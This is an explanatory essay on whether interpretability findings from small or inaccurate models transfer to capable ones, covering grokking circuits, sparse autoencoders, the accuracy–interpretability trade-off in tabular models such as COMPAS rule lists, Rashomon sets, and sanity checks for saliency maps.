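# Do interpretability findings on low-accuracy models transfer to capable ones?

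## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained machine-learning model computes and which inputs drive its output. It is needed because developers don't write the procedure a neural network follows. They design a training process that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs improve. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the abilities their models learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover those mechanisms from the network's internals.

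Many of the most detailed explanations in interpretability research concern models that are small, restricted or poor at their task, because such models have fewer parts to account for. The models people rely on or worry about are the strong ones. Much of the field therefore depends on a three-step inference from an explanation of a weak model to a conclusion about a strong one.

1. The explanation is faithful to the weak model. It matches what the model really computes and does not merely sound right.
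2. The strong model does the same thing in the same way.
3. That thing matters in the strong model: a fair share of the behaviour one cares about depends on it.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A plausible explanation of the weak model may be false. A correct explanation may describe a method that the strong model no longer uses. Or the strong model may still use the method, but only as one small part among hundreds, and get its extra ability from the others. This last failure is the easiest to miss because everything the researcher has claimed about either mechanism is correct.

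### What the weak model's successes leave out

Suppose a weak model gets 600 of a test's 1,000 cases right and a strong model gets 950. Even if the strong model gets right every case that the weak one does, 350 of its right answers, more than a third, are on cases the weak model fails. If the strong model's 50 errors are all on cases the weak model gets right, the number rises to 400. An account of how the weak model succeeds cannot cover these cases, because the weak model fails on them.

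The count covers successes, which are slightly different from mechanisms. A weak model might contain the right mechanism in a faint or obstructed form, and an account of that mechanism could then extend to the extra cases. Showing this would take evidence beyond the accuracy figures.

Both models get the remaining 550 to 600 cases right, but they may do so in different ways. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange as a basketball will score well, even on pictures held back from training. A second classifier could use shape and seams and give identical answers. "It looks for orange" would be a faithful explanation of the first classifier but not the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey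 of mechanistic interpretability, that two models can give the same output for every input while computing it in radically different ways.

### Accuracy, size and capability

Discussions of "weak" models often conflate accuracy, size and capability. Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right on data it was not trained on. Size is the number of weights in the model. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do.

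A network can be small and almost perfectly accurate at one task, yet useless for anything else. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its only task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. Here the clock has 113 hours, so the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Judging by its dimensions, it has roughly 225,000 weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, where it reached nearly 100% accuracy.

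Other combinations are also possible. Sharkey and colleagues cite a result that a language model 1% the size of GPT-3 beats humans at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), but that does not make it a more capable writer than they are. A model that solves a third of a set of research-level mathematics problems has low accuracy on that set but is far more capable than the adding network. An untrained network of any size can still answer at chance.

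The three shortfalls weaken the inference in different ways. If the weak model has low accuracy, an explanation of how it works may partly describe its mistakes. If it is small, it may lack the capacity for methods that a large model uses, or for several methods at once. If it is narrow, it may have no counterpart to the behaviour one wants to understand.

Low accuracy does not by itself rule out transfer, though, as the adding network shows. For roughly the first 10,000 passes through its training data, it gets the training pairs right and does badly on new ones. Then its test accuracy rises sharply, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the general mechanism forms before this rise, which happens as training removes the memorised answers. A snapshot taken just before the rise would still do badly on new pairs, but it would already contain the accurate model's mechanism.

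### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) provides a widely used framework for describing more exactly what is wrong with explaining a model that performs badly. The framework has three standards for an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, usually measured on a test set. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen, so a doctor and a statistician may want different things from the same model.

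The first two standards correspond to two sources of error. A model approximates the relationships in the data, and an interpretation then approximates the model. If the model approximates the data poorly, even a perfect interpretation of the model describes the data poorly, and anything extracted from the model is, in the authors' words, "unlikely to be accurate". An average score can hide this problem because the errors may be concentrated in one class of cases.

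Murdoch and colleagues are concerned with knowledge of the world, such as what drives a disease. Low predictive accuracy is a less direct problem when the goal is to understand another model. The strong model fits the data better, so it has probably learned relationships that the weak model missed, and an explanation of the weak model leaves them out. Inferring from the weak model to the strong one has to start with a faithful explanation of the weak model, and descriptive accuracy is that faithfulness. The framework has no standard for whether two models resemble each other. Its notion of relevance is relevance to an audience, which is different from importance inside a strong model.

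The authors say an interpretation can be useful even when its predictive or descriptive accuracy is fairly low, provided someone checks it externally, for instance with another experiment. For a claim about a strong model, the obvious experiment is to examine the strong model's internals. They also say that practitioners sometimes face a trade-off between predictive and descriptive accuracy. Some dispute this, and others propose instead that models become harder to interpret and then easier again as they improve. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations (2020)* set out to measure whether poor predictive accuracy itself lowers descriptive accuracy.

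### Transformers, features and circuits

A transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, then blocks of simple units called MLP neurons transform the information at each position separately. The model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the layers' contributions add up, researchers can estimate how much each head or block contributed, which is part of why transformers suit this kind of analysis. Researchers often track a language model's loss instead of its accuracy. Loss is an average over tokens, and it is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher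 probability.

Superposition concerns how the vectors hold information. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French. Many neurons respond to several features that seem unrelated. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the space of possible activations (the values the units take on a given input), and these directions are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

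A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second, small network that takes an activation vector *h* from the model under study and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns *h* into a long list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder *D* turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*. In the standard version, training minimises

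‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then name each dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The reconstruction is never exact, so an explanation built on it describes an approximation of the model.

A circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The adding network gives a compact example. By the account of Nanda and colleagues, it first places each input on a circle, storing *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and likewise for *b*. The number *w* is a frequency, a multiple of 2π/113, and the network uses five of them. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs through the identity

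cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and its partner for the sine. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which peaks when *c* is the correct remainder. Summed over the five frequencies, the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Most of the neurons work at a single frequency, which made the circuit unusually easy to read.

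Ablation is the usual test of such an account. The researcher disables a component, such as by fixing its output to zero or to its average, and measures how performance changes. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. The first result indicates that the network needs the key frequencies, and the second that they are sufficient. An ablation can mislead when another component compensates for the missing one. It also measures importance only in the model tested, so an ablation in the weak model cannot show what matters in the strong one.

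### How the best-studied explanation changed

That explanation is among the most thoroughly checked of any neural network, and researchers have since revised it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition with a 59-hour clock. They reported that a network with ordinary attention adds angles, as above, which they called the Clock algorithm. A variant with fixed, uniform attention seemed to average the two points on the circle and read the answer from the slice in which the midpoint falls, which they called the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that variant's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The two small networks seemed to reach their answers by different methods, even though they had the same task and training data.

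Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalyzed the trained models published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same filled disc, the pizza shape. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, does not occur naturally.

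The circle, the handful of frequencies and the ablation results all survive this revision. The account of how the network gets from two separate numbers to their sum, which was central to the explanation, changes. This lowers the confidence we should have that even a carefully tested explanation is faithful, but it also removes what had looked like a clear case of similar networks solving one task differently.

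Whether two models work "in the same way" depends on the level of description. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency (2023)* points out that many different circuits can implement one algorithm. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find more support for the weak version and warn that if only that version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

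Some researchers study small models because they expect the same mechanisms to recur in large ones. Others think explanations are specific to a model's family and task, so that at most the methods transfer. A third view, compatible with either, is that a mechanism can recur exactly in a stronger model and still explain little of that model's advantage.

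## Whether accuracy costs explainability in models of tabular data

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a property, such as age or income. Banks, courts and public agencies use models of such data to estimate risks. If a model short enough to read predicts as well as any other, people can study it directly instead of relying on findings from a weaker model. Researchers have argued since at least 2001 about how often such a model exists.

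### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman described the trade-off in a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling. Statisticians in one culture write down a simple equation for how the data arose, while those in the other let an algorithm find whatever function predicts best. Breiman favoured the second approach but thought that gaining accuracy meant losing interpretability, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave decision trees, which sort cases through a branching series of questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, his own invention, combine many trees and predict better, but he accepted that doctors would have no way to interpret one.

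In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated the same idea with a chart in its call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart showed explainability falling smoothly as accuracy rose. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that anyone could draw a fair version, since it might compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

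She claims more broadly that a *necessary* trade-off is a myth. When the data are structured and the columns are meaningful, she writes, complex classifiers such as neural networks and random forests often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict electrical failures in New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly.

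In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, raised a similar objection with Breiman. Hoadley said a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells the exchange and argues that Hoadley's result is the norm. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were too simple. They were linear formulas, in which risk can only rise or fall steadily with age, and trees from his own algorithm, CART, which uses rules of thumb to choose its questions instead of searching for the best tree overall. Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including formulas with a separate curve for each input, so she and Breiman disagree partly about what "simple"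 means.

### A risk score and a list of three rules

The most cited example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS converts the answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison, into a number from 1 to 10.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a readable model that could match it. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new criminal charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches lists of if-then rules for the one that minimises

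share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

and proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data. With λ set to 0.005, a rule has to cut the error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. A typical list predicts a new charge for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

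The list predicts no new charge for everyone else. Over ten rounds of testing on held-out records, such lists averaged 66.5% accuracy. COMPAS averaged 66.0%, with a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending. That difference is smaller than the variation between rounds, which had standard deviations of nearly two percentage points. A list that used only age and prior offences did about as well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid in which online participants read short descriptions of defendants and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

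All of these figures are low. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right 54% of the time in the Florida data, so the rules and the 137 questions each improve on that baseline by about 12 points.

COMPAS is also a poor test of whether complexity helps. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues ran a better test in the same experiment and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between their rule lists and random forests, support vector machines or several other standard methods. But the complex methods ran on default settings and received only 13 yes-or-no inputs, which left little room for their complexity to help.

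Equal accuracy also doesn't make the rule list an explanation of COMPAS. Two yes-or-no models with these accuracies could agree about almost everyone or disagree about as many as two-thirds of the cases. Even a model that closely reproduces COMPAS's outputs may rely on different inputs. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

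### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from another of Breiman's ideas. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the idea a precise form. Take a class of models *F*, and let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of model *f* on the training data. If *f*\* is the model in *F* with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

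{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the lowest loss is 0.30 and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with a loss of 0.31 or less.

Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some complex model and its neighbourhood, meaning every function sufficiently close to it. Suppose also that every neighbourhood of that size in *F* contains a simple model, much as a polynomial with few terms can lie close to one with many. Then the Rashomon set contains a simple model, whose loss is within θ of the best. The proof also needs a smooth loss, so that similar functions have similar losses.

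Semenova and colleagues use an example to show why the number of good models matters. It has 100,000 possible models and treats a random sample of them as the "simple" ones. If 1% of all the models are good, they calculate that 526 simple models are enough for a 99% guarantee that the best of them performs close to the best overall. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, because real simple models are not a random sample.

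Rudin also explains why large Rashomon sets should be common in fields like criminal justice and credit. Outcomes there are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can behave differently. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts switch to a simpler class, and a larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well.

The argument can fail in three ways. With little noise, the set of good models may be small and isn't guaranteed to include a simple one. The class of simple models may also contain none that are close to any good model, which is likely if "simple" means a list of three rules and the task is face recognition. Even if a good simple model exists, people may be unable to find it, because searching for the best short rule list or scorecard is computationally hard.

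Analysts can't usually measure the set directly either. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the set is probably large if several different algorithms, from boosted trees to logistic regression, all perform similarly. But if logistic regression does well, the analyst already has a fairly simple model, so the rule is more informative when only complex methods have been tried.

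The Rashomon effect weakens inferences from one model to another. A large Rashomon set makes an accurate simple model likely, but it also means that equally accurate models can work in different ways. Breiman made this point with the example of two statisticians whose different models of the same data both pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about nature. A readable model that can replace a black box therefore may not use the same method.

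### Accuracy gaps in recent comparisons

The tightest recent comparison is *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, an audit from September 2026. It compared an explainable boosting machine with models including CatBoost, XGBoost and TabICL. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can plot each input's contribution. CatBoost and XGBoost add up many small decision trees, and TabICL is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables.

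| Model | Predictive score |
|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | 0.8440 |

The largest gap is 0.001. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap below 0.005 would not matter, and the readable model met that standard against every other model. It took a tenth of a second to score the 88,413 people in the test set, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

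The audit also found that the tree-based models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the readable model's, while the pretrained networks' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83. TabICL therefore ranked people noticeably differently from the readable model, even though the two had practically the same score. A description of the readable model might be a fair first guess at what XGBoost has learned from this survey, but it would be a worse guess about TabICL.

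This is a single medical task, and broader comparisons are less one-sided. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a study of nearly 100 datasets in which a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them and some on the rest. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable. The network beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. It matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly short of it on three.

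The accuracy lost by using a readable model also depends on which one is chosen. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly optimise for very sparse models took significantly longer to train. Comparisons that use only a basic decision tree to represent interpretable models will therefore tend to overstate the loss in accuracy.

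These results support a moderate version of Rudin's claim. For tables with meaningful columns, the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models is often zero or close to it, but anyone with a particular dataset still has to check.

### Do people understand the simpler model better?

The trade-off also depends on people understanding "interpretable" models better than black boxes. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, along with the models' accuracy, on two public datasets. One covers 1,044 Portuguese students, and the task is to predict who will fail the final year of high school. The other covers 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task is to predict which houses sold for at least $645,000.

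The researchers trained three black-box methods (random forests, extra trees and XGBoost) and four interpretable ones (a decision tree, logistic regression and two versions of linear regression). They measured overall accuracy and also precision among the 25% of cases that a model ranked highest, because they assumed that a school can tutor only a quarter of its students and tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses.

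| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Only the last row shows a sizeable gap. On houses, logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost in overall accuracy, but on the cases an assessor would visit it scores 0.75 against XGBoost's 0.85. The decision tree comes closest to XGBoost on those cases, seven points behind, but its overall accuracy is lower, at 0.86. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a trade-off that matters in practice. The student scores are probably too high for every model, because some inputs included information from the year being predicted.

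To measure explainability, the team surveyed 168 people working in education and 168 working in property. Each person saw one black-box model and one interpretable model, in random order. Everyone received an overview that included the model's most important features overall. Linear regression also came with its formula, and the decision tree with its diagram. The black box, a random forest, came either with nothing more or with SHAP values, which estimate how far each input pushed a particular prediction up or down.

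For each model, participants then used the profile of a student or house to predict the model's output, and named the feature that most influenced its output overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black-box and interpretable models as groups on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The decision tree did worst on the second task, apparently because many people assumed that the question at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, involved the most important feature. In the education survey, people were best at predicting the output of the black box that came with no extra explanation. The researchers suggest that additional detail overloaded some participants.

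These results show that a readable format does not guarantee understanding, but they don't show that people understood the most accurate models. XGBoost achieved the seven-point gain on houses, but no participant saw it. The random forest they saw had the same top-quarter precision as the decision tree on houses and linear regression on students. The second task also confused some people, who saw an individual profile but had to answer about the model as a whole.

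More fundamentally, the tasks test whether someone can predict a model's output, not whether they know how it works. A teacher may correctly guess that a model will flag a student with several past failures without knowing how the forest combines its trees. Bell and colleagues accept this distinction and compare it to operating a television without knowing how it produces a picture. Being able to predict the output may be enough for a school administrator, but not for someone who wants to know whether another model uses the same mechanism.

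### Can the trade-off be dissolved?

The philosophers Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz think that the trade-off can often be resolved without moral judgments about how much accuracy or openness is worth. In *Shaking up the dogma*, they say that they know of no proof that it exists. They doubt that one would be easy to construct, because accuracy has a narrow definition while interpretability is vague and varies with context. They assume for the sake of argument that it does exist, and set out two conditions that any real trade-off must meet:

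1. The two goals conflict, so that nobody can achieve both at once.
2. The choice between them is hard, because each option is better in some relevant way and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

The first condition may not hold for tabular data. If a rule list is as accurate as COMPAS, a court can have both accuracy and interpretability. The second condition may not hold in scientific discovery. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, and nobody yet understands the mechanisms of protein folding well enough to build a readable model that competes with AlphaFold. They argue that, for now, accuracy clearly comes first in this case.

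The first route works where the measurements support it. The second makes the decision easy, but scientists who choose AlphaFold still give up a readable model. Grote and Buchholz ask which model to choose, and the second route is a reasonable way to answer that, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what AlphaFold computes.

They also suggest distillation, in which a complex model makes the breakthrough and researchers later train a simpler one to reproduce most of its performance. They acknowledge that nobody has tried this with AlphaFold. Even if it succeeded, the simpler model might reach the same answers by a different method, as with ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS.

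They urge caution about the user studies. Participants usually work online with nothing at stake and have never used the model before, so some of their confusion might wear off with practice. Another criticism is that participants are rarely experts. Bell and colleagues partly avoided this problem by recruiting from the relevant industries, but the other criticisms apply to their study too.

### Images and language

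Rudin limits her claim about simple models to noisy problems, in which the input does not settle the answer. A defendant's record, for example, does not determine what the defendant will do next. She argues that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language because those problems have little noise (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair), and that they have brought no improvement on many noisy problems because there was little left to gain.

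Noise in a task doesn't guarantee that a simple model can match a complex one. Predicting the next token is noisy, because many words can reasonably follow the same sentence opening, yet large networks do it far better than simple models. The assumption about neighbourhoods seems to matter more for language. No function that fits on an index card comes close to what a good language model computes, so even a large set of good models need not contain a simple one.

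The form of the data also matters. A condition like "more than three prior offences" is meaningful by itself, unlike the brightness of one pixel. Even a short rule list over pixels would be useless, and Rudin says that sparsity in pixels makes no sense as a standard of interpretability.

Her alternative for images is a prototype network, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training examples. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training examples. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the deep networks they build on. But they are still deep networks with a more readable final stage, and the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, remain opaque. Grote and Buchholz note that the meaning of "interpretable" has changed here from simple to informed by human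 ways of reasoning.

The theory is also less developed for images. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for computing Rashomon sets for images, which finds many good prototype networks. According to the paper, all earlier methods handled yes-or-no predictions from tables. Prototype networks are still neural networks, so finding many good ones doesn't show that a much simpler model would be good enough. For language, the closest thing to a direct test is to train transformers under constraints that make them readable, and so far those models have been less capable than unconstrained ones.

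## Explanations taken from inaccurate and untrained models

An explanation can accurately describe a model even when the model is wrong about the world. If a bank's model gives heavy weight to applicants' postcodes, the explanation that it relies on postcode is correct, whether or not living in a particular place makes anyone more likely to default.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found that researchers often treat an explanation of their model as evidence about the outcome itself, such as what makes customers leave, without saying so. They reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for explaining individual predictions. This happened in 42.5% of the papers. In leading journals the figure was 16.1%.

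As the framework of Murdoch and colleagues implies, this slip is riskier the worse the model predicts.

### An outcome that depends on two inputs together

Imagine a lamp with two switches, A and B, that lights when exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

| A | B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| on | off | lit |
| off | on | lit |
| on | on | off |

Suppose the data contain all four combinations equally often, and an analyst fits a linear model, with 1 for on or lit and 0 for off:

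prediction = *c* + *a*·A + *b*·B

The lamp is lit half the time whether A is on or off, and the same is true of B. Neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp, so the best fit has *a* = *b* = 0 and *c* = ½, and the model predicts ½ in every case. Any rule for turning ½ into a yes or no gives the same answer every time, so the model scores 50%.

The linear model's two weights are both zero, which means it uses neither input. This explanation is completely faithful to the model, but A and B together determine whether the lamp is on. A decision tree that checks one switch and then the other gets every case right, so the finding that neither input matters would be wrong about both the tree and the lamp.

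A slightly more accurate model can mislead in a different way. The rule "lit if at least one switch is on" is also linear, with a cutoff, and gets three of the four cases right. Both its weights are positive, which suggests that turning on A makes the lamp more likely to light, but this is false when B is already on.

SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in the prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. When A is on and B is off, the tree predicts 1 against an average of ½, and SHAP assigns ¼ to each switch. For the linear model, it assigns zero to both. Both results are correct for their models, so the failure here comes from the linear model, not from SHAP.

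### Three studies of accuracy and explanation quality

In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Brian Liu and Madeleine Udell deliberately lowered accuracy by training models on less and less data. They used 25 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and kept each test set fixed. At each training size, they drew 200 random samples, trained several kinds of model on each sample and ranked the inputs by importance. They then measured how similar the rankings were and how often the most common top three inputs appeared.

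Both scores rose with accuracy. When accuracy was low, XGBoost explained with SHAP gave the most consistent rankings of inputs for the model as a whole. When accuracy was high, ranking the inputs by the size of their logistic regression coefficients did best. The researchers conclude that if several methods predict well, a simpler one may give better interpretations.

These scores measure repeatability, so a method that produced the same wrong ranking every time would get a perfect score on both. Smaller training samples also differ more from one another, so some of the decline may be due to the lack of data rather than to inaccuracy. And logistic regression's coefficients describe that model exactly, however badly it predicts. The study therefore shows that retraining a poor model is more likely to produce a different explanation, not that inaccurate models are harder to describe faithfully.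 This instability is still a bad sign for transfer, since an explanation that changes when a model is retrained on similar data is unlikely to hold in a stronger model.

Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from formulas they had written, so that they could check explanations against the known truth. The datasets differed in the number of inputs, how strongly the inputs were correlated, and how many curved effects and interactions the formula contained. For each dataset, they trained three models in each of four accuracy bands, from 70–75% to 85–90%. They then changed one input at a time and checked whether its SHAP value moved in the same direction as the true outcome.

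The share of checks where the directions agreed rose by an average of 0.104 with each step up one band (0.05 in accuracy), or about 0.3 over the three steps from the lowest band to the highest.

High accuracy still did not guarantee a correct explanation. Even for the best model on each dataset, SHAP's ranking of the inputs sometimes had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true ranking. The researchers also compared the ten best models for each dataset, which were all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset, the input that ranked first for one model ranked eleventh out of 20 for another. This disagreement is another example of the Rashomon effect, and it is why the researchers call accuracy "necessary but insufficient".

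They found that when the ten models had similar SHAP rankings on a dataset, those rankings tended to be close to the truth (a correlation of 0.79), so disagreement among the rankings is a useful warning sign. How often the models made the same predictions was almost unrelated to how accurate the rankings were (0.09).

The word "necessary" needs a qualification. The simulations all had the same amount of noise, so a low-accuracy model had usually missed something it could have learned. But real outcomes may be hard for any model to predict, as with reoffending in Florida, where complex methods did no better than short rule lists. The relevant measure is how far a model falls below the best achievable accuracy, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

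In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues studied the question in image models. They trained seven neural networks on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and again on photographs that might contain kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. Four explanation methods produced heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's output. The researchers compared each heat map with a box around the bird, or with the pixels that experts had marked as kahikatea. The score is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area is hotter than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

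Here are the results on birds for two of the four methods:

| Network | Accuracy | Guided GradCAM score | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.507 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.614 | 0.678 | 0.643 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.705 | 0.622 | 0.681 |
| VGG-11 | 0.717 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.758 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| DenseNet | 0.764 | 0.649 | 0.641 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.661 |

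Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and explanation score ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 on birds, depending on the method, and from 0.67 to 0.79 on trees. Jia and colleagues call this strong, but with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations does. There are also clear exceptions to the trend. SqueezeNet is ten points less accurate than VGG-11 but has much better heat maps, and ResNet-50 scores higher than the slightly more accurate Inception-V3 on all four methods.

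The team also followed each network through 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and explanation score were positively correlated for every network, method and dataset, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.97. This result is more consistent, but any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, whatever the reason they rise.

The scores also measure how well a heat map matches the bird's location, not how well it matches what the network computes. If a network recognises a seabird by the water behind it, a faithful heat map should highlight the water and score badly. Heat maps of more accurate networks may therefore score better because those networks rely more on the bird. In that case, a faithful map of a weak network would be a poor guide to which pixels a strong network uses.

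### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

A network with random weights is the extreme case of an inaccurate model. It has learned nothing, so if a method produces a convincing explanation of it, that explanation must come from something other than learning.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, the kind of heat map described above. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided BackProp drops negative values from this calculation as it works backwards through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture.

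The researchers started with Inception v3, a model trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the layers nearest the output to those nearest the input, until all the weights were random. At each stage they compared the saliency maps with those from the fully trained model.

The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even when all the weights were random. The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, did change. The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

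In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised these labels, getting more than 95% of the training images right, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would if the network had learned to recognise digits. The researchers compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. An explanation that stays the same after that change does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

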